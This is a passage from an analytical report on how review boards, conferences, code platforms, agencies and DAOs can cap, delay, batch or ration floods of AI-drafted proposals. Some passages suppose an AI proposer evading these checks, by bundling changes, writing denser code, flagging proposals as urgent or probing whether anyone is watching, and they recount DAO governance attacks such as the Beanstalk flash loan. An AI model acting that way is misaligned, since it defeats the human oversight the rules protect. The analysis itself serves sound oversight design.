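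The board can largely avoid this, because its organisation knows which AI systems it runs. The board can count proposals by department or in total, regardless of how many copies of a system wrote them. GitHub similarly counts an agent's pull requests towards the limit of the user who runs the agent, so running more agents doesn't raise that limit. But an open platform can't easily tell whether ten accounts belong to ten different people.

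A venue can make new accounts harder to get. Gault reports that since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where previously an academic email address was enough. The Next Web describes the requirement as a way to reduce submissions from accounts that exist only to post AI-generated papers. The present cap allows each account at most 24 places a year, so a paper mill will pay for another account only if it costs less than those places bring in. A tighter cap would lower the price worth paying, as would a real risk of losing the account.

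Counting every author, as the political science journal does, makes taking turns pointless. It also restricts honest groups more, especially when a lab director's name goes on everything the lab writes. And it gives people a reason to leave a name off a paper, which would make author lists less accurate.

For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026, about 20% of submissions were of this kind, and about 40% of those had authors with several such papers. The easiest way to avoid the limit is to list a qualified reviewer as an author, even if that person did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges that its rule creates an incentive for such "gift authorships" and is watching for them.

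Partly to contain this, ICLR also bars anyone from appearing on more than 20 submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026, and ICLR finds it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers. It set the limit so high because junior researchers can't always control which papers their supervisors join. A reviewer willing to sell authorship could therefore still do so about 20 times a year. The limit is weak for one person, but a thousand evasive papers would need at least 50 such reviewers, and someone might notice that many.

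Submitters can also avoid a cap by spreading their proposals across institutions instead of identities. GitHub admits that a limit within one project doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of projects at once, and it is exploring controls that would cover several projects. Each project still benefits from its own limit, but maintainers as a group bear the burden, because each may spend an hour finding out that the same contributor is not worth their time.

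### Larger proposals

A cap that only counts proposals also encourages larger ones, as Naito expects. Sometimes the institution wants this. If a researcher merges five papers on parts of one study into a single full paper, arXiv's moderators have less to do, and readers get the whole study in one place.

Suppose the board takes an hour to review a proposal that contains one change. It spends 10 minutes opening the proposal, recalling the background and recording the decision, and 50 minutes examining the change. Ten such proposals take 600 minutes, while one proposal containing all ten changes takes 510, so bundling saves the members 15% of their time. But the cap was meant to limit their work. If the AI system fills each of its 90 places with a bundle of ten, the board needs 765 hours a week for review and has 100.

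Bundles also make it harder to reject individual changes. If nine changes are useful and the tenth is risky, the board has to accept the risk or lose the nine. Legislators face the same problem with budget bills that carry an unpopular clause. The board can insist that the proposer split the bundle, but members first have to notice the risky change, and they may miss it in a hurried review of a long proposal.

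A limit on proposal size would help, as would a token bucket in which larger proposals use more tokens. The board might deduct one token for every 50 changed lines. Length is a crude measure of checking time, though, since a single line in the payment system can need more thought than 500 lines of routine tests. An AI system can also stay within either limit by writing denser code, which takes longer to read. Naito's cost score has the same problem.

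Proposals are likely to get larger even if nobody is trying to get around a cap. AI systems can complete longer tasks each year, so a single proposal can contain more work. At the software company, the median pull request grew by about three quarters even though the company was trying to increase the number of pull requests. If the board's proposals grew by the same proportion, and checking time grew with them, checking 90 proposals would take about 157 hours instead of 90.

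A fixed cap therefore protects the checkers less each year unless somebody keeps lowering it. If checking time per proposal doubled annually, the board would have to lower its cap from 90 a week to less than one within seven years to keep the workload constant. It could instead cap the hours of review and estimate how many each proposal needs when it arrives. A limit on the number of open proposals needs no estimate, because fewer new ones can enter when members spend longer on each, but it works only if members actually take the extra time that harder proposals need.

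## Cooling-off periods and decisions in batches

Unlike a cap, a cooling-off period leaves throughput alone and raises only latency, the time from a proposal's submission to its decision or effect.

Suppose the AI system submits 1,000 proposals a week, and the board must wait seven days after each one arrives before deciding on it. The board has nothing to decide in the first week, but 1,000 proposals become ready for decision every week after that. Over the first year, the rule reduces the board's load only from 52,000 proposals to 51,000, and the members still have 100 hours a week for 1,000 hours of work. The wait doesn't spread out a rush either, since proposals that arrive together on one Monday become ready together on the next.

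A longer waiting period doesn't let reviewers read a larger share of the proposals. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 proposals a week, and the organisation's lawyers and accountants have 40 hours a week to look for objections. At 20 minutes per proposal, they can read 120 a week, or 12%. If the board extends the wait from one week to four, they have four times as long, but 4,000 proposals are waiting instead of 1,000, so they still read only 12%. If the board capped submissions at 100 a week, they could read every one.

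A waiting period is enough by itself only when the board and the likely objectors can already keep up with the volume of proposals. Otherwise, it also needs a cap on the number of proposals. Waiting may reduce the load a little if some proposals become pointless in the meantime. For example, an agent might submit a fix on Monday, find a better one on Thursday and withdraw the first.

A waiting period can also make a cap on open proposals stricter than intended. If the board allows 50 open proposals, including those still waiting, and each must wait two weeks, then by Little's law at most 25 a week can get through. To handle 90 a week with the same wait, the board would have to allow at least 180 open proposals.

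### What the time is for

Some waiting periods protect people from their own haste, such as the few days a customer may get to cancel a doorstep purchase. An AI system would probably propose much the same thing if someone ran it again a week later, but the person who set it to work or the person who approves its proposal may be in a hurry. *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix* (Tuman, 2026), a consultant's blog post, suggests that GitHub impose a "thinking delay" that grows with each burst of activity. A team whose agents had opened five pull requests in a minute might have to wait ten minutes to open another. Tuman hopes that developers would spend the pause reading the code, but offers no evidence that they would. The delay also acts as a loose rate cap, since a team could still open about 650 pull requests a day unless the pauses kept growing.

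A waiting period can also give other people time to object. This is useful whoever wrote the proposal, because outsiders may know things that the proposer and the board don't.

A waiting period sometimes serves to give slow evidence time to arrive. A change to a program may run well for days before it fails, and the board can only discover this by trying the change on a small scale during the wait. Evidence about the proposer can also arrive. If the board discovers on Thursday that its AI system has been misreading a database all week, it can withdraw all the proposals still waiting, perhaps 1,000, before any take effect. This may be the best reason for a wait specific to AI proposers, since a single AI system can repeat the same mistake in everything it writes, while a hundred human authors would be unlikely to share one.

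Finally, a waiting period leaves time to cancel a decision before its effects become irreversible. This is useful for a payment or the deletion of records, but much less so for a change to a website's wording, which the board can undo.

### Public comment on US rules

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires waiting periods in most federal rulemaking. To make a rule that binds the public, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and then publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Major rules, roughly those with the largest economic effects, have to wait 60 days, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* reports that the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days.

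During the comment period outsiders can still change the rule, while the later delay mostly gives them time to prepare for it. The comment period matters because somebody has to read the comments. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that the agency must consider what the public sends and respond to the significant points, and that anyone who thinks the agency broke the procedure can go to court.

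AI systems have begun to draft such rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write regulations. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer as saying a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

Faster drafting wouldn't shorten the 30 or 60 days each rule is open for comment, but it could produce many more rules to read. Agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year. If each spent 60 days open for comment, about 330 would be open at any time. With ten times as many rules, about 3,300 would be open, and the charities, companies and citizens who comment would have no more time or staff to read them. They could use AI to write their comments, but agencies are also developing AI tools to sort comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model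 Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). An agency could then meet every deadline while its officials read very little of what people submit.

### Timelocks and the Beanstalk theft

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, control software and money on a blockchain by voting on proposals. Votes usually come with tokens that anyone can buy. In many DAOs an approved proposal is a program that runs without further human approval, so some first hold it in a *timelock*, which delays it for a set time.

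Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs, half of which vote on the blockchain. Of these 24, nine have no delay between approval and execution, and the others wait one to three days. The delay lets users who dislike a change withdraw their money before it takes effect. It also gives a project time to cancel a proposal that has already passed, as Aave, a lending project, has done nine times. Users have a strong reason to pay attention during these waits, because their money is at stake and they can leave without anyone's permission.

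Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal 24 hours after someone submitted it. The wait failed to stop an attacker who used the procedure on 17 April 2022. The attack caused losses of about $182 million and made the attacker a profit of about $76 million, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024).

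The attacker submitted the malicious proposals and let the day pass. They then took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. Depositing the money with Beanstalk gave them 79% of the votes. They approved the proposal, drained the project's funds and repaid the loan, all in that one transaction (*Balancing Security and Liquidity*, 2025).

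The proposals had been public for the whole day, one of them presented as a donation to Ukraine. The security firm Halborn notes that the delay was meant to give people a chance to prevent such attacks, but that the malicious proposal apparently went unnoticed. The delay also came too early. It ran before the vote, and the transfer followed the vote immediately, so the money was gone by the time anyone could see the result. If Beanstalk had counted only the votes of people who had held their stake for some time, a flash loan would have been useless. Even without that rule, a reviewer who had to read every emergency proposal and had the power to stop it might have prevented the theft.

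A longer wait would not necessarily have helped. Synthetify, another DAO, had a seven-day voting period. Over two months in 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals to find out whether anyone was watching, and nobody else voted on them. The attacker then submitted a proposal with hidden code that withdrew the organisation's funds, and it passed unopposed. An AI system could run the same kind of test with almost no effort.

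In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance and proposed to take control of the project's remaining funds. People noticed, one of the founders called on users to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days later, a second attacker tried with more tokens. The users noticed again, but they no longer had enough votes to defeat the proposal, and nobody had a veto. They stopped the attack by threatening to pass a proposal of their own that would have locked the money away permanently, and by paying the attacker about $10,000 to withdraw.

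Pahari and colleagues studied ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough tokens to pass a proposal. Five failed, and they report that in each case a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify the vote, though the first attack on Indexed Finance doesn't seem to fit this pattern. Yuan Finance also had someone with a veto, but that person let the malicious proposal through. A waiting period helps only if somebody has the duty to read the proposal, the power to stop it, and enough time to do both, so a system that produces 1,000 proposals a week still needs a cap.

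Under some rules, a proposal takes effect unless someone objects. US agencies use such "direct final rules" for uncontroversial changes, and GAO found no reported adverse comments on the 12 major ones it reviewed. That could mean the agencies chose suitable changes or that few people read the rules. In DAOs that count silence as consent, only certain trusted parties may submit such proposals. Otherwise, as Pahari and colleagues point out, an attacker could wear voters down by making them reject one harmful proposal after another. An AI system that can submit 1,000 proposals a week should need approval for each one, so that unread proposals fail.

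The proposal must also stay the same while people examine it. In 2023 an attacker copied a proposal that users of Tornado Cash, a service for making cryptocurrency payments private, had already accepted, and added a feature that let the attacker replace its code after the vote. Votes cast at the last minute can also defeat a waiting period. In July 2024, voters at the lending project Compound had already rejected two malicious proposals and probably expected to reject the third. The attackers cast 82% of the votes in its favour during the last 34 minutes, and it passed. Some DAOs now extend the vote if it reaches the required turnout late. The board could likewise restart the waiting period whenever the proposer edits a proposal.

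### Deciding in batches

A board can also collect proposals and decide on them together at set times. The best-developed argument for this comes from stock markets, where the proposals are orders to buy and sell.

Most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time. Suppose a trader is offering a share at £10.00 when public news makes it worth £10.05. The trader hurries to cancel the offer, and others hurry to buy at the old price. Even if they all read the news at the same instant and have identical computers, the exchange has to process one message first, and whoever sent it gains five pence. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this design for a race to become slightly faster. Firms spend heavily on things like microwave links between exchanges, and their rivals have to match them. Other investors pay as well, because traders who post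 offers charge more to cover the risk that someone faster will exploit an old price.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. An earlier version of the paper, from 2013, suggested one second. Everyone who wants the share at its old price is then in the same batch, so they have to outbid one another, and the price rises towards £10.05. Being ten microseconds faster than a rival helps only if the news breaks in the last ten microseconds of a batch. With batches of a tenth of a second, that would happen about one time in 10,000.

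*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) later measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they don't show who lost. The study used nine weeks of exchange messages from 2015 that included the failed attempts. A typical large company's shares had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. The races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Each was worth only about £2 on average, but the total would come to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

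They also estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade without delay, by 17%. Both figures need some caution, because the $5 billion extends results from one exchange to the whole world, and the 17% is a calculation, since the exchange they studied had not switched to batches. Budish also helped devise the remedy, though the races themselves are in the exchange's own records.

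The board creates a small version of this race if it accepts the first 90 proposals each week. If it instead collects proposals until Friday and then chooses 90, a department that submits on Thursday has as good a chance as a system that submitted on Monday. The interval has to be long enough for the slowest proposer the board wants to include. A tenth of a second puts computers on equal terms, but people may need a week. Batching removes only the advantage of arriving early. A system with 1,000 entries in the batch still crowds out a department with one, unless the board also has a rule for dividing the places.

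Members who see a week's proposals together can more easily notice duplicates, or a risky change that the proposer has split into harmless-looking steps. They also know when to pay attention. Feichtinger and colleagues report that some DAOs are trying votes at regular intervals, such as monthly, partly to stop proposers from exhausting voters with spam.

Unlike an exchange, the board can't clear a batch by calculation. If the members leave all their reading until Friday afternoon, they create the sort of rush that preceded the worse drug approvals in December. They would need to read throughout the week and decide on Friday. Waiting until Friday to decide adds an average of three and a half days if proposals arrive evenly.

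### Waiving the wait in an emergency

Some proposals can't wait, such as a repair for a security hole that attackers are already using. But any exception for emergencies will also attract impatient or malicious proposers. The Beanstalk attacker needed the emergency procedure because it allowed a proposal to run as soon as the vote passed.

US agencies may skip the comment period for "good cause", when it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency itself decides to waive the period, but it must publish its reasons, and courts ultimately decide whether they are good enough, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Often the agency issues an *interim final rule*, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. GAO reviewed 116 major rules of this kind from January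 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 71% of them and asked for comments on 99%.

Agencies never replaced 69% of interim rules with a final version under the Obama administration, and 82% under the first Trump administration, according to an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. Many of these rules may have been sensible, and some may have drawn no serious objection, but they stayed in force whether or not anyone had reconsidered them.

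An expiry date would change that, because an agency that did nothing would lose its rule instead of keeping it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, stops short of requiring one. Its *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends that agencies take comments for at least 30 days, and usually 60 for major rules, and then reaffirm, modify or withdraw the rule. While ACUS was drafting this advice, the White House budget office (OMB, 2024) argued that an expiry date was unnecessary and that agencies should concentrate on answering serious objections within a reasonable time. Given the figures of 69% and 82%, it is hard to rely on agencies to do so. However, an expiry date could also cause a useful rule to lapse because the agency was busy. According to the summary site PolicyRisk,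 ACUS also recommends that an agency normally seek comments before extending a temporary rule, which stops it from renewing the rule indefinitely without consulting anyone.

Court review can come too late. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use the good-cause exception when repealing rules they considered unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that many of the administration's changes take effect before courts can examine them. If an agency unlawfully postpones a compliance deadline, companies may already have benefited from the delay by the time a court restores the deadline.

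Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count in which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules between January and July 2025. That share isn't obviously unusual. From 2003 to 2010, agencies issued 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal, although the counts may not use the same method. The stronger complaint is that agencies now stretch the exceptions to notice and comment to cover substantial policy changes. In 2026 a federal court struck down parts of a rule on immigration appeals for this reason. The government had presented those parts as matters of internal procedure and foreign affairs, and it has appealed the ruling.

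The board shouldn't let the AI system decide what counts as urgent. If the system marked one proposal in ten as urgent, those alone would take up all 100 of the board's hours. A named board member could decide instead, and any change approved as urgent could lapse after a week unless the full board confirmed it.

The board can also limit what an emergency approval may do. MakerDAO's emergency shutdown lets a group of token holders halt all transactions, whereas Beanstalk's emergency procedure could run a proposal that gave away everything the project held. A mistaken halt can do harm, but people can usually restart what they stopped. Changes that can't expire or be undone, such as payments, would have to go through the ordinary wait, or at least need a second member's approval.

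The later review should cover the waivers as well as the changes. A member who approves one urgent repair a month is probably using the waiver as intended. If half of all changes go through as emergencies, either the ordinary wait is too long or people have learned that calling a change urgent gets it approved fastest.

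## Proposal throughput as a resource to be allocated

A cap sets how many proposals the board reviews each week, but not whose. When people want to submit more proposals than the board can review, each one it takes up displaces another, with or without a cap. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a manuscript without review because it had more submissions than its reviewers could handle. The editors had apparently not judged the paper less important than the ones they sent out for review.

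Naito agrees that patent offices, courts and journals are important and that everyone has a right of access to them, but rejects the conclusion, often drawn by defenders of unlimited intake, that these institutions must process every submission as soon as possible. A hospital, for example, treats everyone without treating them all at once. When an overloaded institution has no rule for who goes first, its reviewers may also fall back on an applicant's affiliation or reputation, which favours people who already have standing. A stated rule can favour them too, but outsiders can read it and object.

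### Why submitters overfill a queue

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, showed that too many people will join a queue even when they can see how long it is and are free to stay out, and that a toll on entry can often fix this.

Naor's model is the simple queue with random arrivals and one checker, except that each newcomer sees how many proposals are already open and decides whether to add another. Suppose a decision is worth R to the submitter, each week of waiting costs C, the fee is p and the board reviews μ proposals a week. A submitter gains by joining as long as the number of open proposals, including the new one, is no more than

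(R − p) × μ / C,

rounded down, as *Estimation of service value parameters for a queue with unobserved balking* (2024) gives the rule. If a decision is worth £1,000, a week's wait costs £500, the board reviews 100 proposals a week and entry is free, people keep joining until 200 proposals are open.

The best number for the group is lower, even though a planner in this model cares about the same things as the submitters. *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025) explains that the numbers differ because people who join count their own wait but ignore the delay they cause for those who come later.

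Without a limit, if 300 willing submitters turn up in an average week, the queue stays close to 200. The board's 100 decisions are worth £100,000 a week and the waiting costs £99,750, which leaves £250. By Naor's method, the best limit is five open proposals. The board would then be idle only about 0.3% of the time, because someone new turns up about every 20 minutes. After waiting costs, its decisions would be worth about £97,500 a week.

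A toll of £975 would keep the queue at five, but the board would collect nearly all of the gain. Submitters as a group would be no better off than in the long queue unless the board returned the money. A plain limit of five open proposals would make the queue just as short, and the submitters who got in would keep the gain.

Another of Naor's results is a reason not to let an institution keep the tolls. *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) notes that an operator who maximises revenue never lets more people join than would be best for everyone, and often lets in fewer.

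Naor's submitters dislike waiting, whereas an AI system with a finished draft loses very little by it. If a week's wait cost £5 instead of £500, submitters would keep joining the queue until 20,000 proposals were open, but the best limit on open proposals would rise only from five to nine.

### One hundred places, three hundred submitters

It usually matters whose proposals get reviewed, but in Naor's model it doesn't, because every proposal is worth the same. Suppose 300 people each use an AI system to draft one proposal a week, and the board can review 100. A third of the drafts are worth £1,000 to the organisation, a third £400 and a third £100. Who has which is random each week, and people know what their own drafts are worth.

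| Means of allocation | Worth of reviewed proposals per week | What submitters give up |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | £50,000 | Nothing |
| Equal quota, one proposal every three weeks | £81,000 | Their two weaker drafts |
| Fee of £500 | £100,000 | £50,000, which goes to the board |
| Tradable permits | £100,000 | Buyers pay sellers |
| Waiting in person | £100,000 | About £40,000 worth of time |
| An hour of qualified review per proposal | £125,000 | 150 hours of work |

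The lottery admits an average selection of drafts. It can't favour the rich or the well connected, but it does favour anyone who enters more often. If one person used an AI system to enter 100 drafts and the other 299 people entered one each, that person could expect about 25 of the 100 places. A lottery therefore needs a limit on entries per person.

The quota does surprisingly well because people who may submit only once in three weeks will compare three drafts and send the best. The board gets this selection without reading anything. But the advantage depends on each person's drafts varying in worth. If the same 100 people always had the best ones, the quota would do no better than the lottery.

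A £500 fee keeps out every draft worth less than £500 to the organisation if people will pay up to what their proposals are worth to it, but often they won't or can't. A rich laboratory can pay for a weak paper more easily than a student can pay for a strong one, and a paper mill will pay whenever its customers cover the fee.

With tradable permits, the board would give each person one permit every three weeks and let them sell it. People with drafts worth £1,000 would buy from people with weaker ones, and the price would settle somewhere between £400 and £1,000. Someone without money would at least have a permit to sell. But permits would also reward people for inventing submitters, since each fake identity would bring in about £8,700 a year at £500 a permit.

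Waiting in person selects the same drafts as the fee if everyone values their time equally. To deter people whose drafts are worth £400 to them, the wait has to take up time they value at slightly more than £400, and each of the 100 people who do wait loses time worth that much. Nobody else gains that time, whereas a fee goes to someone who can use the money.

Review labour is the only contribution in the table that creates more places. If the submitters of half the 300 proposals can each supply an hour of qualified review, the board can review 250 proposals instead of 100. It takes the 150 that come with a reviewer and draws 100 by lot from the rest. The figure of £125,000 assumes that an hour of review from a submitter is as good as an hour from a board member, which is optimistic when people review only because they have to.

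Quotas also need a rule for joint work. The political science journal charges every author in full, which leaves five constant co-authors with three manuscripts a year. If each author were instead charged a fifth, the group could submit 15, and adding five names of people who did nothing would raise that to 30. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a compromise. Each of n authors pays

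1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

A manuscript counts as 1 against a sole author's limit and about 0.44 against the limit of each of five co-authors, so the five colleagues could submit six manuscripts. Adding five spurious names would let them submit only two more.

A quota can also depend on quality. JPART, a public administration journal, allows each author three manuscripts a year, but only two if the editors reject both without sending them to reviewers. This gives authors a reason to hold back weak drafts, although the editors still have to look at each manuscript to judge its quality.

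### A fixed price or a fixed number

In the example, the board knew that a fee of £500 would bring exactly 100 proposals. In practice it would have to guess, and a better AI drafting tool could make the guess badly wrong within a month. The board would then receive too many or too few proposals. A cap would keep the number at 100, but the excluded proposals could be more or less valuable than the board expected.

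The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which error is worse in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Weitzman's regulator doesn't know firms' costs, but the reasoning carries over to a board that doesn't know what a place is worth to submitters. Let b be how much less each further proposal is worth than the one before, and h how much more harm each further proposal does to review than the one before. If the board's estimate of what proposals are worth has a typical error of σ (sigma), the average advantage of a fee over a cap is

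σ² × (b − h) / (2b²).

The fee is better than the cap when b is larger than h, and worse when b is smaller. Suppose b is £2 and σ is £100. If proposals are worth £100 more than the board expected, 50 more will arrive under the fee. When h is £1, the reviewers can handle them at little cost, and the fee is better by £1,250 a week on average. When h is £10, the extra proposals do so much damage that the cap is better by £10,000 a week on average.

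A board with plenty of spare time resembles the case where h is £1. A board near full capacity resembles the case where h is £10 or more, because waiting times rise very steeply as it fills up, while the formula assumes that the harm of each extra proposal grows at a constant rate. Weitzman's result therefore favours a fixed number of proposals over a fee when the board is overloaded. The choice matters less if the board can change the fee every week, because it could keep raising the fee until only about 100 proposals arrived.

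### Paying with a reviewer

ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has the most elaborate scheme in use. It combines a cap with required work, a lottery and quotas. According to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, which ARR published in June, in some cycles the system had received more good-faith papers than it could handle.

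| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs, who oversee the reviews | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |

In May the organisers coped by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and assigning more reviews to authors who had submitted several papers. Many authors were upset, partly because they learned of the extra work only after submitting, and the organisers admitted that the quality of reviews might suffer.

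ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), announced on 11 September, replaced this with a cap. The organisers will review only as many papers as they have reviewers for. A paper is guaranteed a place only if it names a "service contributor", a qualified person who will work as a reviewer or chair in the same cycle. One contributor can support at most two papers, which means up to ten reviews. The contributor need not be an author but must vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference.

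Papers without a contributor, or whose contributor fails to register within 48 hours of the deadline, enter a lottery for any capacity left over, and the organisers reject those that lose. If someone agrees to support more than two papers, the organisers choose at random which ones count. Contributors who drop out must find a replacement, or they lose the papers they support and any they co-wrote. Each author may submit at most 20 papers per cycle, including at most five as first or joint first author. The organisers can penalise or ban accounts that repeatedly submit or endorse poor work.

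The limit of two papers per contributor comes from experience with earlier rules. From April 2024, at least one author of each paper had to volunteer as a reviewer, but some big laboratories named the same senior author on all their papers (ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*). These laboratories therefore received far more reviewing than they supplied. In February 2025, the organisers began to require four reviews for each paper a volunteer supported, up to 16, so the fifth and later papers required no additional reviews (ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025)).

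The chance of winning the lottery depends on how many reviews contributors write beyond what their own papers need. In May, 38% of papers came from authors with no publication record that the organisers could find. Suppose that 38 of every 100 papers have no contributor and each paper needs three reviews. If contributors wrote five reviews for every paper they supported, the most the policy allows, they would supply 310 reviews for the other 62 papers, enough to cover all 100. If they wrote four per paper, they would supply 248, enough for the 62 papers and 20 of the 38. If they wrote three, they would cover only the 62 papers, and the lottery would have no places.

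The policy first applied to papers due on 12 October 2026, and that cycle runs until 20 December, so there are no results yet on whether it protects review quality. The organisers say the details are still in progress.

### Charging for what takes time to check

Naito's cost score is meant to account for size, which a plain cap ignores. For a patent application, a computer might count the pages, the claims (the numbered statements of what the patent would cover) and the references. It divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. It can also give some features more weight than others.

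An application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual pages but few claims or references scores 10, because the floor of 1 stops short lists from cancelling out a long text. The medians come from a fixed period, ideally before AI drafting became common. Otherwise the medians would rise as applications grew, and the score would gradually stop flagging long ones.

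Nobody has tested the score against actual review times, but the design caps reviewers' hours, which protects reviewers even when the score is wrong. If the score underestimates how long an application takes to review, reviewers finish fewer applications that week and the rest wait.

Submitters who exceed their allowance or the permitted score can still enter by a slower route. Naito sets four requirements for it:

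1. Nobody, human or AI, judges the content of a submission at this stage.
2. The route takes no reviewer time that grows with the number of submissions.
3. Submitters pay with the time of a person whose identity the institution has verified, since money and fake accounts are too easy to multiply.
4. Every submission has its own cost, so that one payment can't clear a whole batch.

The laboratories that named one senior author for all their papers had found a way around the fourth.

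Naito shows that making people wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and the end can meet all four requirements. With a base time of two hours, an application that scored eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. The wait would stop someone from filing 100,000 machine-written applications, but it wouldn't deter anyone with a valuable one. If an application scoring twice the threshold is worth $10,000 and a stand-in costs $30 an hour, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to make filing not worthwhile. Naito doesn't recommend the mechanism, because the burden would fall hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office.

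Patent fees show how submitters respond when an institution charges for countable features. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th. According to research that Naito cites, the number of claims fell after the office introduced new excess-claims fees in 2008, but the breadth of protection applicants obtained did not. In the United States, applicants pay for each claim after the 20th but almost nothing for extra length, and their descriptions have grown longer for two decades. Canadian practitioners advise clients to combine several claims into one.

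Charging changes what people submit, and it may save examiners some work. In a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications, those with more claims took longer to examine. But some of the saving disappears when applicants move material to a part of the application that costs less. Counting several features at once makes this harder, because an applicant who cuts claims may have to lengthen the text. However, an AI system can rewrite an application to satisfy all the counts far more cheaply than a lawyer can. The US office also tried limiting claims directly, but later withdrew the limit.

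### Newcomers and the cost of getting in

Requiring authors to supply a reviewer for each paper is hardest on people who have never published, since they can't review and may not know anyone who can. These newcomers also account for a large part of the reviewer shortage that the requirement is meant to fix. ACL Rolling Review considered letting each newcomer submit one paper without a reviewer, but decided against it because most of the authors who supplied no reviewer were submitting only one paper anyway. Authors must also supply a reviewer for resubmitted papers, since these take as many people to review as new ones.

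If the lottery gave newcomers an even chance, one in eight would lose three times in a row and, with cycles about ten weeks apart, go more than half a year without a review. ACL Rolling Review has widened its qualifications for reviewers and plans to match newcomers with mentors. These measures may help more than better odds would, because each newcomer who qualifies adds reviewing capacity.

In 2026 ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers that had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on its programme committee, so an hour spent on such a paper was less likely to lead to a publication. But the organisers said many of these papers were excellent, and a random draw would have been as likely to exclude those as the worst ones. ICLR's 2027 quotas rely partly on such a draw. If authors exceed them, the organisers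 reject excess papers at random until everyone is within the limit.

Software reviewers also treat newcomers differently, usually without a formal rule. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. If a newcomer seemed to have submitted AI-written code and might not stay around, only 17% said they would treat the pull request like any other, and 56% said they would first ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change.

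The respondents put little weight on reputation. Only 23% said that an active GitHub profile would strongly influence whether they found a newcomer credible, while 82% said this of a professional response to initial feedback. Many thought it fair to be stricter with contributors who left the explaining and testing to the reviewer, and were less willing to teach them. Judged by these responses, ACL's reliance on publication records looks crude.

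But the reviewers' preferred test uses up the time that the rule was supposed to save, because a reviewer has to write feedback before seeing how someone responds to it. The test would fail the first two of Naito's requirements. Asking for a written explanation takes less time, but an AI system can write that too. A publication record is a cruder test, but it takes a reviewer no time, and an institution with thousands of submissions may have no better option.

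The survey also has a gap on fairness, because it records what reviewers say they do, and the people who ran it didn't seek out the newcomers whose work reviewers turn away. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 software projects in which people who contributed only once had their work merged about 18% less often than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Some of those contributions were probably worse than before, but the figure suggests newcomers lose places under informal rationing too.

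An inventor who files late can lose a patent to a rival, and a litigant has a right to be heard, which an author submitting to a journal does not. Naito would therefore record the legal date of each submission on arrival, so that waiting delays only the decision, and would exempt urgent types of cases. A cap on how many lawsuits one person may file would be much harder to defend than a cap on papers.

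### Setting the limit and checking it

All of these schemes depend on knowing how many proposals reviewers can assess well. Naito suggests that an institution estimate this from its own records. For each type of task, it would compare reviewers' daily workload with the faults they missed and the approvals that later had to be reversed. It would then set the limit safely below the workload at which errors begin to rise.

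These records arrive late, so the board also needs quicker measures. It can record *dwell time*, which is how long a checker has a proposal open, and the *override rate*, which is the share of proposals that checkers reject or change. Each is ambiguous by itself. A proposal can stay open while the checker is away, and a falling override rate may mean either that the AI system has improved or that the checkers have stopped examining the proposals.

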